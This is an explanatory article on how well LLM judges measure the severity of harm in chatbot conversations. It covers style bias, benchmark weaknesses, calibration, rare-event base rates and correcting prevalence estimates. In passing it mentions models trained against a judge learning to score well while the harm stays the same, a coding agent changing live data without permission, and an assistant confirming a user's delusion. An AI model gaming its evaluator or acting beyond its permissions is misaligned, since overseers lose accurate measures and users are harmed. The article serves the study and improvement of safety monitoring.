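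People can fix a rubric far more easily than a model. Wallach and colleagues recommend agreeing on an explicit definition of the concept, in words that people outside the technical team can dispute, before building the instrument. Yang and colleagues did something similar, counting an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. With these criteria, GPT-4o scored 0.786 on their benchmark, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.730 using the rubric they started from.

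But an explicit rubric still leaves room for interpretation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several judges applied the same six-part rubric to the same English answers. Anthropic's Haiku rated most answers in one category unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. The other judges did not apply this standard. Haiku was probably scoring whether a chatbot should answer, while the others were scoring the content of the answer.

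The premise about experts has a more basic problem. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to check a measurement against. Chehbouni and colleagues add that researchers often collect human ratings with vague instructions or undefined criteria, then treat them as the truth. Biskupski and Kleber's reference labels for 534 cases all came from one person, so when a judge disagreed with that person, nobody could tell which was wrong. On contested subjects such as hate speech, disagreement between raters may also reflect real differences in how people experience a text, which a single "correct" label hides.

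Expert judgments are easier to defend as the true answer when a written policy defines the construct. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the true answer can then be an expert ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, much as a court's ruling settles whether someone broke a contract. But the score then measures a breach of policy, and a serious breach may do little harm.

Even if the experts are right, a judge may agree with them for the wrong reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, give the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that has only learned to look for apologies will agree well with people on that set, but will fail on answers without them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors on surface features alone. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67%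 of the labels in five public test sets where the task was to pick one of two texts, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can therefore agree with such labels partly by noticing style.

Agreement between a judge and a human is better evidence of validity when it holds across different kinds of text. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts with those of one human annotator, who labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement on unsafe answers was high in English (a kappa of 0.92) and still good in Chinese and mixed-language text (0.82 and 0.81). A judge that relied only on stock English phrases would be unlikely to agree this closely with the annotator in all three.

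The step from agreement to measurement needs a further test. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must meet two conditions. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and it must change its verdict when an edit changes the construct. They define two quantities:

S = P(verdict stays the same | the edit should not matter)

R = P(verdict changes | the edit should matter)

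Suppose a chatbot tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance now. Adding "please" should not affect the severity score, but replacing "now" with "next week" should raise it sharply. Let S be the share of edits of the first kind that leave the score unchanged, and R the share of edits of the second kind that change it. A judge that always gives the same score has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its score after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for each judge, though neither is useful. Reliability studies mostly measure S, which does not determine R.

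In the experiment, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators determined which edits ought to matter. With each judge's cut-off set so that S was at least 0.90, the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two thirds of the changes they should have detected. They detected broader claims ("in this basin" became "in all basins") better than more certain ones ("may improve" became "consistently improves"). That weakness would be worrying in a judge of medical advice, because "may help" and "will cure" can lead a patient to very different decisions.

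The figure of 0.319 should not be assumed to hold for harm, though. Dev and colleagues had already made a similar measurement, although Chen and colleagues say they know of no earlier one. Dev's group edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each broke the rubric of a harm benchmark. Three judges gave the expected verdict on 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. Those edits could be extensive, which made them easier to notice than a change of one or two words. Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment for harm, with minimal edits and several levels of severity, would be cheap and useful.

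The last step is to act on the score, and whether that is justified depends on the consequences. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a score for demeaning language to suppress a chatbot's output. The company might block text that members of a minority had asked for to help them write about their own lives. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that when developers train models against a judge, the models may learn to produce output that the judge scores well, so the score can improve while the harm stays the same. But many actions are mild. If a flag only means that a trained person reads the conversation, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, and the reader makes the decision. The same score would need much stronger support if a flag automatically closed an account.

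### Style, length and authorship

A severity score should not depend on an answer's style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this with 11 judges from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The judges compared the safety of paired answers on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. One test paired each answer with a copy that differed only in style, so the right verdict was always a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers changed the style of all the answers from one of the two models being compared and recorded how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the judges, in percentage points. A positive number means that the judge rated answers with the stylistic feature as safer.

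| Feature | Against its own copy | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Comes first in the pair | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Cites an authority | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Same content in more words | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Ends with an offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

Apologies and other features of wording generally had much smaller effects in the realistic test, perhaps because judges rely less on style when the answers differ in content. These effects still matter when two models are close, since a model that habitually apologises could gain up to 15 points over an equally safe one. The order of the answers affected seven of the 11 judges more in the realistic test than in the other one, but this isn't a problem when a judge scores one conversation at a time.

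The larger models agreed with human raters more often but were not consistently less sensitive to style. A jury of three models with opposing biases reduced the effects of apologies and answer order but did not remove them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that changes of style alone can still flip safety judges' verdicts. Its rubric includes an instruction to consider the content and not the tone, so such an instruction may not fully remove the effect of style.

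Length seems to have little effect on harm scores. In the table above, longer wording made little difference. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that, among 998 refusals, longer ones received slightly higher harm scores, with a correlation of 0.21. Length therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores (0.21 squared), and 96% of the refusals got the lowest score. The study did not vary length on its own, so the longer refusals may also have differed in content.

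Hedging is harder to classify because it can be either style or substance, so Chen and colleagues leave it out of their list of harmless edits. A warning in front of exact instructions for a weapon does not make them less dangerous. But "This may not be safe for people with kidney disease" makes medical advice safer, and a good judge should give the advice a lower harm score because of it. If the rubric excludes all disclaimers, the judge will treat the weapon instructions correctly but overstate the harm of the medical advice.

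A judge may also score answers from its own model family differently. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which judges favoured such answers, and others in which the bias grew when the judge was closely related to the model that had produced the training data. Most of this research concerns the quality of answers. When scoring harm, judges can instead be harsher on their own family. In the study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave GPT models' answers relatively high harm scores. A team that compares its own model with competitors should therefore include a judge from an unrelated developer, without assuming which direction the bias takes.

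### A benchmark that word-counting nearly wins

HarmMetric Eval, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests whether a scoring method can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. For each harmful request, it includes four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless answers refuse, warn or redirect the user, and three are about something else. The other two repeat the request or agree to help but provide nothing, as in an answer that says only "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide."

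For each request, a method gets half a point if it scores the lowest-rated harmful answer above all three safe ones. It then gets another half if that answer also scores above all the irrelevant and useless ones, or a quarter if it ties with the highest of them. Suppose a judge gives the harmful answers 9, 8, 8 and 6, the safe answers 1, and the empty agreement 7. The judge earns only 0.5, because 6 is below 7.

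ROUGE-1 recall and METEOR, two old methods that compare words, beat every existing judge in the test. Both compare the answer with a reference text, which here is a harmful answer to the same request. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference text's words that also appear in the answer. METEOR is a related measure that also recognises different forms of a word.

| Method | Overall | Irrelevant answers | Empty agreement |
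|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.976 |
| METEOR | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o with the best existing rubric | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o with the new rubric | 0.786 | 0.887 | 0.679 |
| New trained classifier | 0.896 | 0.909 | 0.967 |

The last two columns explain most of the surprising result. GPT-4o was better than word-counting at recognising irrelevant answers but much worse at recognising empty agreement. In one case, a judge scored an empty promise to explain how to steal a neighbour's puppy at 1.0 and an answer that described actual methods at 0.67, although its rubric classed bare agreement as harmless. ROUGE can hardly make this mistake, because a ten-word answer to a question with a 100-word reference cannot have a recall above 10%.

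Counting words doesn't assess harm, yet it outperformed all existing judges on this benchmark, so a high score there can't by itself establish that a judge measures harm. The benchmark also doesn't test severity, because it doesn't require judges to rate one harmful answer as worse than another. The result does not mean that counting words is a good way to measure harm. The method needs a harmful reference answer for every request, which nobody has for ordinary conversations, and it would give a low score to a dangerous answer that used different words from the reference.

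Yang and colleagues used ROUGE scores to help train their own classifier, which scored 0.896 on the new benchmark, against 0.436 for HarmBench's classifier. On a separate set of human labels from HarmBench, their classifier agreed with people 82.9% of the time, against 82.5% for HarmBench's. The two tests are meant to measure much the same ability, but the new classifier is far better on the first and hardly better on the second.

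### Critics and pragmatists

Chehbouni et al., Wallach et al. and Chouldechova et al. criticise current practice using ideas from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy. Chehbouni et al. argue that people adopted model judges before anyone had properly examined them. Validation usually means showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, which is just one kind of evidence and is only as good as the ratings. Wallach et al. object that developers tend to go straight from a broad idea such as "safety" to a test, so no one can say exactly what the test measures. *LLJ Cards* (2026) turns such criticism into questions for people who use judges to work through.

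Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates, the share of attacks whose answers a judge labels harmful, can be compared only if they measure the same thing. One study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

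The judge must also make the same kinds of mistakes on both sides. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports is, on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

In their example, two AI systems each give a harmful answer to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge nevertheless reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

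| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

A reader would conclude that system A is safer, when the only difference is in how the judge classifies the two systems' answers. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful and rarely made that mistake with other models.

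Pragmatists reply that a proxy only has to be good enough for the decision at hand, and that the realistic alternative is often that nobody reads the conversations. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models and concluded that judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. In Wang's study of factual errors, judges and people ranked 15 models in much the same order (a correlation of 0.89). The judges rated many individual errors too severely, but that may not matter to someone who only needs the ranking.

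Wallach and colleagues argue that tests which "kind of work" are no longer enough now that people use these systems so widely. That is true for some decisions, but it doesn't follow that every team needs seven kinds of evidence before sorting transcripts.

Both sides can accept all the results so far, because they mainly disagree about whether a judge's past success will continue. To test this, a team could pick one decision, such as which 50 conversations to read each day, and compare the judge's choices with those experts make independently. It would then repeat the comparison after a change that breaks the usual link between style and harm, such as a new model that stops apologising. If the judge still chose much the same conversations as the experts, the pragmatists would have a strong case. If its choices got much worse while its agreement on the old test set stayed high, the critics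 would be right that the judge had been using style as a shortcut, which the test set hadn't revealed.

A judge must be tested on the decision its scores will inform, because it can score consistently without being useful for that decision. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a 102-case study in which a judge passed every test of how it treated duplicates but failed both strict tests of usefulness for the task.

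On present evidence, the pragmatists are probably right about sorting transcripts from a single system, where the answers are fairly uniform in style and a person reads the highest-scoring ones. The critics are right about published comparisons between systems, because different models write differently and errors that depend on style are likely to favour one of them.

### The missing outcome

Researchers nearly always check a harm score against someone's opinion of the same text, whereas hospitals can check their scores against deaths and admissions to intensive care. Three kinds of outcome might help researchers validate harm scores.

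Confirmed incidents are the closest equivalent to a death or a hospital admission. A company could check whether the judge gave high scores to conversations that preceded a fraud or an injury. But such incidents are rare and hard to trace. Suppose 2% of conversations are severe and one severe conversation in 1,000 leads to a confirmed incident. A company would then need about 50,000 conversations for each incident, and 5 million to collect 100. Many victims never learn that a chatbot was involved, and those who do may not report it. Outcomes also depend on luck, since one user may ignore dangerous advice that another follows. And if someone acts on a flag and prevents the harm, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

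Enforcement decisions that survive an appeal are more plentiful, and they involve a second look at the case, often with new information from the user. However, people can appeal only if the company acted against them, so these decisions leave out the severe conversations that the judge missed. They also make the flags look more accurate than they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the judge flagged 65, of which 16 were severe. Suppose the company suspends all 65 users, and 30 of the 49 who did nothing severe appeal and win. The other 35 suspensions stand, so 54% of the flags appear correct when only 25% are. Reviewers also decide whether someone broke the rules, not how much harm they did, and they may defer to the original verdict if they can see it.

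An expert uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly give some participants access to the model, leave the rest with ordinary tools such as web search, and compare how well the two groups perform a task that safely stands in for a harmful one. To validate a judge, they could also have the judge score the answers participants received and check whether higher scores went with greater success. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups convincing, but it does not do the same for this second comparison, because more skilful participants may ask better questions and so receive more dangerous answers. Researchers would have to assign the answers at random as well. Such trials are expensive, and volunteers doing a harmless substitute task may behave differently from determined criminals. Because the trials measure added capability, they are also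 of little use for validating scores of emotional manipulation or bad medical advice.

The problem is smaller for AI agents that act on computers, because their actions leave traces. When a coding agent changes live data without permission, the company can record how long the repair took, what it cost and whether any data was permanently lost. Someone who hasn't seen the judge's score could then use those records to rate the severity. The company would also need to rate a random sample of unflagged sessions, including extra sessions from just below the threshold, to learn about harm the judge missed. For conversations, a weaker check is whether high scores coincide with events that should accompany harm, such as user complaints. Complaints are a poor measure of severity, because people complain about trivial things and the worst-affected users may say nothing. But if the scores bore no relation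 to complaints, the team would have good reason to question whether they measure harm.

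## Calibration: turning scores into probabilities and rates

Calibration is the agreement between what a score states in absolute terms and what turns up in the cases that get that score. A judge's probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the conversations to which it gives a 70% chance of being severe really are severe, and likewise for every other value:

P(severe | judge's probability = p) = p

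Severity levels can be calibrated too, provided the rubric ties each level to something a person can check. Level 3 on MIT FutureTech's scale covers direct financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, so a judge is calibrated at that level if the incidents it rates 3 caused losses in that range. If the reference is an expert's rating, the expert should also rate those incidents 3. In Giovanny and colleagues' study, the judge was not calibrated at level 4 by this second standard, since the reviewer changed most of the level 4 labels. If a scale defines only its two ends, a 7 has no definition precise enough to check, so a team has to work out what probability or level of harm it corresponds to.

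### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score separates severe cases from the rest. It is usually measured by the C-statistic, or AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one severe and one non-severe case in which the severe case scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes a model that gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success 0.10. Its C-statistic is 1, but its probabilities are wrong, and a threshold of 0.50 catches none of the failures.

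*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers neglect calibration, using an example from medicine. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham are two British models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a test on 2 million patients, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

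### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the predicted probability against the share of cases in which the event occurred. On a perfect curve the two are equal everywhere. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 conversations one of three probabilities, and experts then label them all:

| Judge's probability | Conversations | Truly severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
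| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% |

**Calibration-in-the-large** compares the judge's average probability with the proportion of conversations that are severe. Here both are 50% because the judge's errors at the two ends of the scale cancel, so the judge passes.

The **calibration slope** picks up those errors. It uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so that 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The slope is *b* in this equation, which statisticians fit to labelled cases:

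log(odds of severe) = a + b × log(odds according to the judge)

In the table, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 0.63. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. Calibration-in-the-large uses a separate equation with *b* fixed at 1, where a negative *a* means that the judge overestimates in general.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on data from patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease, the model's calibration slope was 0.63, so its predicted risks were too extreme. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the risks were also too high overall, even though the disease was more common there.

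Neither number can replace the calibration curve. A judge whose log-odds are all too high by the same amount has a perfect calibration slope, but every probability it gives is wrong. Stevens and Poppe (2020) found in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* that 17 of 33 papers validating medical models used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

Precise calibration curves need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. To include 200 severe conversations, a random sample would need about 10,000 conversations if 2% are severe, and about 200,000 if one in 1,000 is.

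### Two repairs

Logistic recalibration fits the equation above to labelled cases and uses it to adjust the judge's later probabilities. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.63, a 90% becomes 80% and a 10% becomes 20%. The method estimates only two numbers, so a moderate sample can be enough. It can also turn severity scores into probabilities if the score replaces the judge's log-odds in the equation. If *a* is −8 and *b* is 1, a score of 7 means a 27% chance that experts would call the case severe, and an 8 means 50%. This use assumes that each extra level multiplies the odds by the same factor, which few rubrics justify.

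Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of severe harm. Suppose experts label 20 conversations at each level and call 30% severe at level 6 (6 of 20), 20% at level 7 (4 of 20) and 60% at level 8 (12 of 20). Because level 7 has a lower share than level 6, the method merges those two levels and gives both 25% (10 of 40). Level 8 keeps its 60%.

This suits an ordinal scale, but every step needs enough labels. If 12 of 20 cases at level 8 are severe, the 95% confidence interval for that level's severe rate runs from 39% to 78%, and with 120 of 200 it narrows to between 53% and 67%. A team with a few hundred labels will usually do better with the logistic version or a coarser scale.

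Neither repair makes a judge better at telling severe cases from harmless ones. If a judge gives both kinds a 7, recalibration can only give a more accurate probability that a case scored 7 is severe.

### How well calibrated moderation models are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models, which are trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The test used about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, and roughly half of the items were harmful. Each general-purpose model chose whether to flag an item or let it pass, and Hu measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to that choice.

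The main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The invented judge above would have an error of 0.08. The six general models had errors from 0.126 to 0.368, and all six were overconfident. The guards averaged 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

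A model can have a low calibration error and still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. An average error can also obscure large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, with an error of 0.03, but its error on harmless items was 0.73 because it confidently flagged most of them.

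Hu then applied temperature scaling, a simpler form of logistic recalibration that divides every log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama, the temperature was 9, which turns a confidence of 99.9% into 68%. The models' choices stayed the same, because a probability above 50% remains above 50%. But if a team flags only items above 90%, recalibration would greatly change which items it flags, so it should set its threshold after recalibrating.

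The six general models are small, openly available ones from a few years ago, but newer products have similar problems. Decision models, which became popular in autumn 2026, return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe sells one called Jev and promises that its probabilities are calibrated. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) tested Jev on search results, not harm, and found that only 66% of the pairs Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A recalibration with two parameters, fitted on 2,257 labelled pairs, removed much of the error and also worked on a later set.

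Microsoft warns that its decision model's probability is not the chance that the model's verdict is right (Kim and Qardahji, 2026, *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*). The model passes a response when the probability is 0.75 or more. Verdicts within 0.15 of that cut-off were right 51% of the time, and the rest were right 74% of the time.

### When severe cases are rarer than in the test

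A judge that is perfectly recalibrated on a test set can still be badly wrong on real traffic, where harm may be much rarer. Half of the items in Hu's test were harmful, but severe harm may occur in only 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

Suppose a judge's 90% is correct on a half-harmful test set. The odds are 9 to 1 after seeing the score and were 1 to 1 before it, so the score multiplied the odds by 9. In traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is severe, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. In general:

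new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds in test set)

| Share of cases that are severe | What the judge's 90% means |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The base-rate correction subtracts the same amount from every case's log-odds, so it changes calibration-in-the-large but not the calibration slope. A team that knows both base rates can apply it without new labels.

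The calculation assumes that severe cases get the same mix of scores in the test as in traffic, and that harmless cases do too. Test sets often break this assumption. Some contain harmless items written to look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Ordinary harmless conversations are easier to recognise, so the probability that a high-scoring conversation in traffic is severe could be higher than 0.9%. Severe cases may also be subtler in traffic, which would lower that probability. Labelling conversations from the traffic itself would give the actual figure.

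Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that a fixed model may be calibrated for one company and not for another, even if both define spam identically. The companies can receive very different amounts of spam, but the model gives both the same probability for the same message. Molas therefore recommends treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled cases. This advice seems right for any judge that a vendor calibrated on the vendor's own data.

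According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev's probabilities are rounded to steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, so it can't report a chance of one in 1,000. The steps are also too coarse at the top of the scale. If Jev were calibrated on a test where half the cases were harmful, a score of 0.99 would mean only a 9% chance of harm at a base rate of one in 1,000. A 90% chance at that base rate would require a score of about 0.9999.

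### From flags to a true rate

The correction needs the base rate in traffic, which is often exactly what a team wants to find out. The share of flagged conversations is a poor substitute. Rogan and Gladen published a remedy in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. It takes the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues used for a judge's reported rate and solves it for the true rate:

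true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and flags 1.2% of conversations. The estimate is (0.012 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.22%, so more than four flags in five are false. With other values of specificity the answer changes completely:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
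|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.33% |
| 0.995 | 0.78% |
| 0.99 | 0.22% |
| 0.985 | −0.34% |

A negative estimate of the rate means that, at the assumed specificity, the judge should have produced more false positives than its total number of flags. Either the assumed specificity is too low for this traffic or chance has distorted one of the inputs. Suppose the judge flags ten of 1,000 conversations that experts labeled harmless. The estimated specificity is 0.99, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.982 to 0.995, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%.

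Correcting a rate for the judge's errors can fail in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover a rate from a judge that never flags anything.

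The size of the correction also depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find pairs of similar review comments. With these values, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20%, because false positives and misses cancel out at that rate. For rare harms, false positives nearly always outnumber misses.

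Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies errors when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this quantity for a judge marking two models' answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so an error in the second model's inputs would grow about elevenfold. Using one set of error rates for both models is therefore risky. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, doing so led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

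### Combining human labels with judge scores

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, a team could skip the judge and have people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when that would be better. The corrected judge has its greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is very accurate. On a set of human votes about chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat the same number of human labels.

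A judge compares even less favourably with human labelling when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.22% and a team using the judge above wants a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the team needs about 48,000 labelled harmless conversations to estimate the judge's specificity precisely enough. Labelling a random sample of about 8,600 conversations gives the same precision without the judge, if the labellers make no mistakes.

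Prediction-powered inference uses both sources. It starts from the human rate in a random sample and adjusts it if the judge flagged an unusual share of that sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find 0.26% of the sample severe, and the judge flags 1.4% of the sample but only 1.2% of all traffic. The sample probably contains slightly too many severe cases. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ would be about 0.17, because only about 17% of the judge's flags are correct, and the estimate would fall to 0.23%. Using this judge would save the team only about 15% of its labels.

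The sample must have the same base rate as the traffic. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased when the base rates differed, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate did not, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same. Another option, proposed in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This helps most when labels are scarce, but it introduces a small bias.

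For rare harm, a better plan is to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately:

true rate = share flagged × share of those that are severe + share unflagged × share of those that are severe

Suppose 1.2% of conversations are flagged, and people read 1,000 of those and find 169 severe. Flagged conversations then contribute 1.2% × 16.9%, or 0.20 percentage points, to the true rate. If people also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find none severe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged conversations are severe. Together, the 4,000 labels put the true rate roughly between 0.2% and 0.3%.

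### One in 1,300 Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* shows how much these corrections matter for a published rate. Sharma and colleagues started with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure the potential for disempowerment, and four measure factors that may increase it, such as the user's vulnerability.

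The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, as when the assistant confirms a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary, severe value judgment distortion occurred in about one in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion in one in 6,000. The sample is so large that the 95% interval around 0.076% runs only from about 0.072% to 0.080%, but that interval doesn't account for errors in Opus's ratings.

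To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. The conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues included extra cases that a model had rated severe. Opus matched the person exactly on 74.3% of the ratings and came within one level on 96.3%.

We can learn very little about a rate this low from within-one accuracy. Moderate reality distortion potential occurred in about one conversation in 245. Suppose the published rates were exactly right, and another judge's only mistake was to rate every moderate conversation severe. Its within-one accuracy would be 100%, but it would report a severe rate of 0.48%, more than six times the true rate. A judge that rated every conversation "none" would be within one level on 99.5% of ordinary traffic and would find no severe cases. The validation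 set is a harder test than ordinary traffic because it includes extra severe cases, but those cases can't show how often Opus mistakenly rates an ordinary conversation severe.

That false-positive rate matters most here. If Opus and the screener together catch 90% of severe cases, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.073% |
| 99.95% | 0.029% |
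| 99.92% | below zero |

Fifty conversations are too few to tell these rows apart. Showing with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 99.99% would require checking about 30,000 non-severe conversations and finding that the judge rated none of them severe. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of which would involve severe reality distortion potential. Under the middle row of the table, the number would be about 29,000.

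The claim that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe is plausible, but the validation doesn't establish it. Missed cases could make the claim false, whereas false positives only make the published rate too high. Assuming every severe rating is correct, the true rate would exceed one in 1,000 if the system caught fewer than 76% of severe cases. In a separate check on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screener dropped about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. That check used Opus as the reference, so it didn't measure how many cases Opus itself would miss.

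Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives a broad understanding of patterns, not "high-precision estimates or definitive quantification of disempowerment rates". Anthropic's public summary says that the researchers validated the classifiers against human labels and that the ratings are automated assessments of subjective matters, but it gives the rates without the warning about precision.

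False positives are less likely to explain the study's larger differences. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. To produce that gap through false positives alone, Opus would have to wrongly flag about seven in every 100 harmless conversations about relationships.

Privacy makes a better check difficult, because no person read the ordinary conversations. People could label several thousand more of the feedback conversations, whose users agreed to share the text, and estimate the judge's error rates from those. But the screener passed 21.6% of the feedback conversations and only 7.35% of the ordinary ones, so those error rates may not hold for ordinary conversations.

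## False alarms when severe cases are rare

When severe harm is rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms, because it has so many harmless conversations to get wrong. Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are severe, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. Two possible thresholds give these results:

| | Threshold 7 | Threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|
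| Severe conversations flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Severe conversations missed | 100 | 400 |
| Other conversations flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 55% |
| Reviewers needed, at 100 flags each per day | 109 | 11 |

Precision follows from the other rates:

precision = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

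With a threshold of 7, precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. The same judge and threshold would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set in which half the conversations are severe. A team that had seen only the test result might hire a handful of reviewers when it needed 109.

Raising the threshold to 9 removes about 9,490 false alarms a day but leaves another 300 severe conversations unread. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

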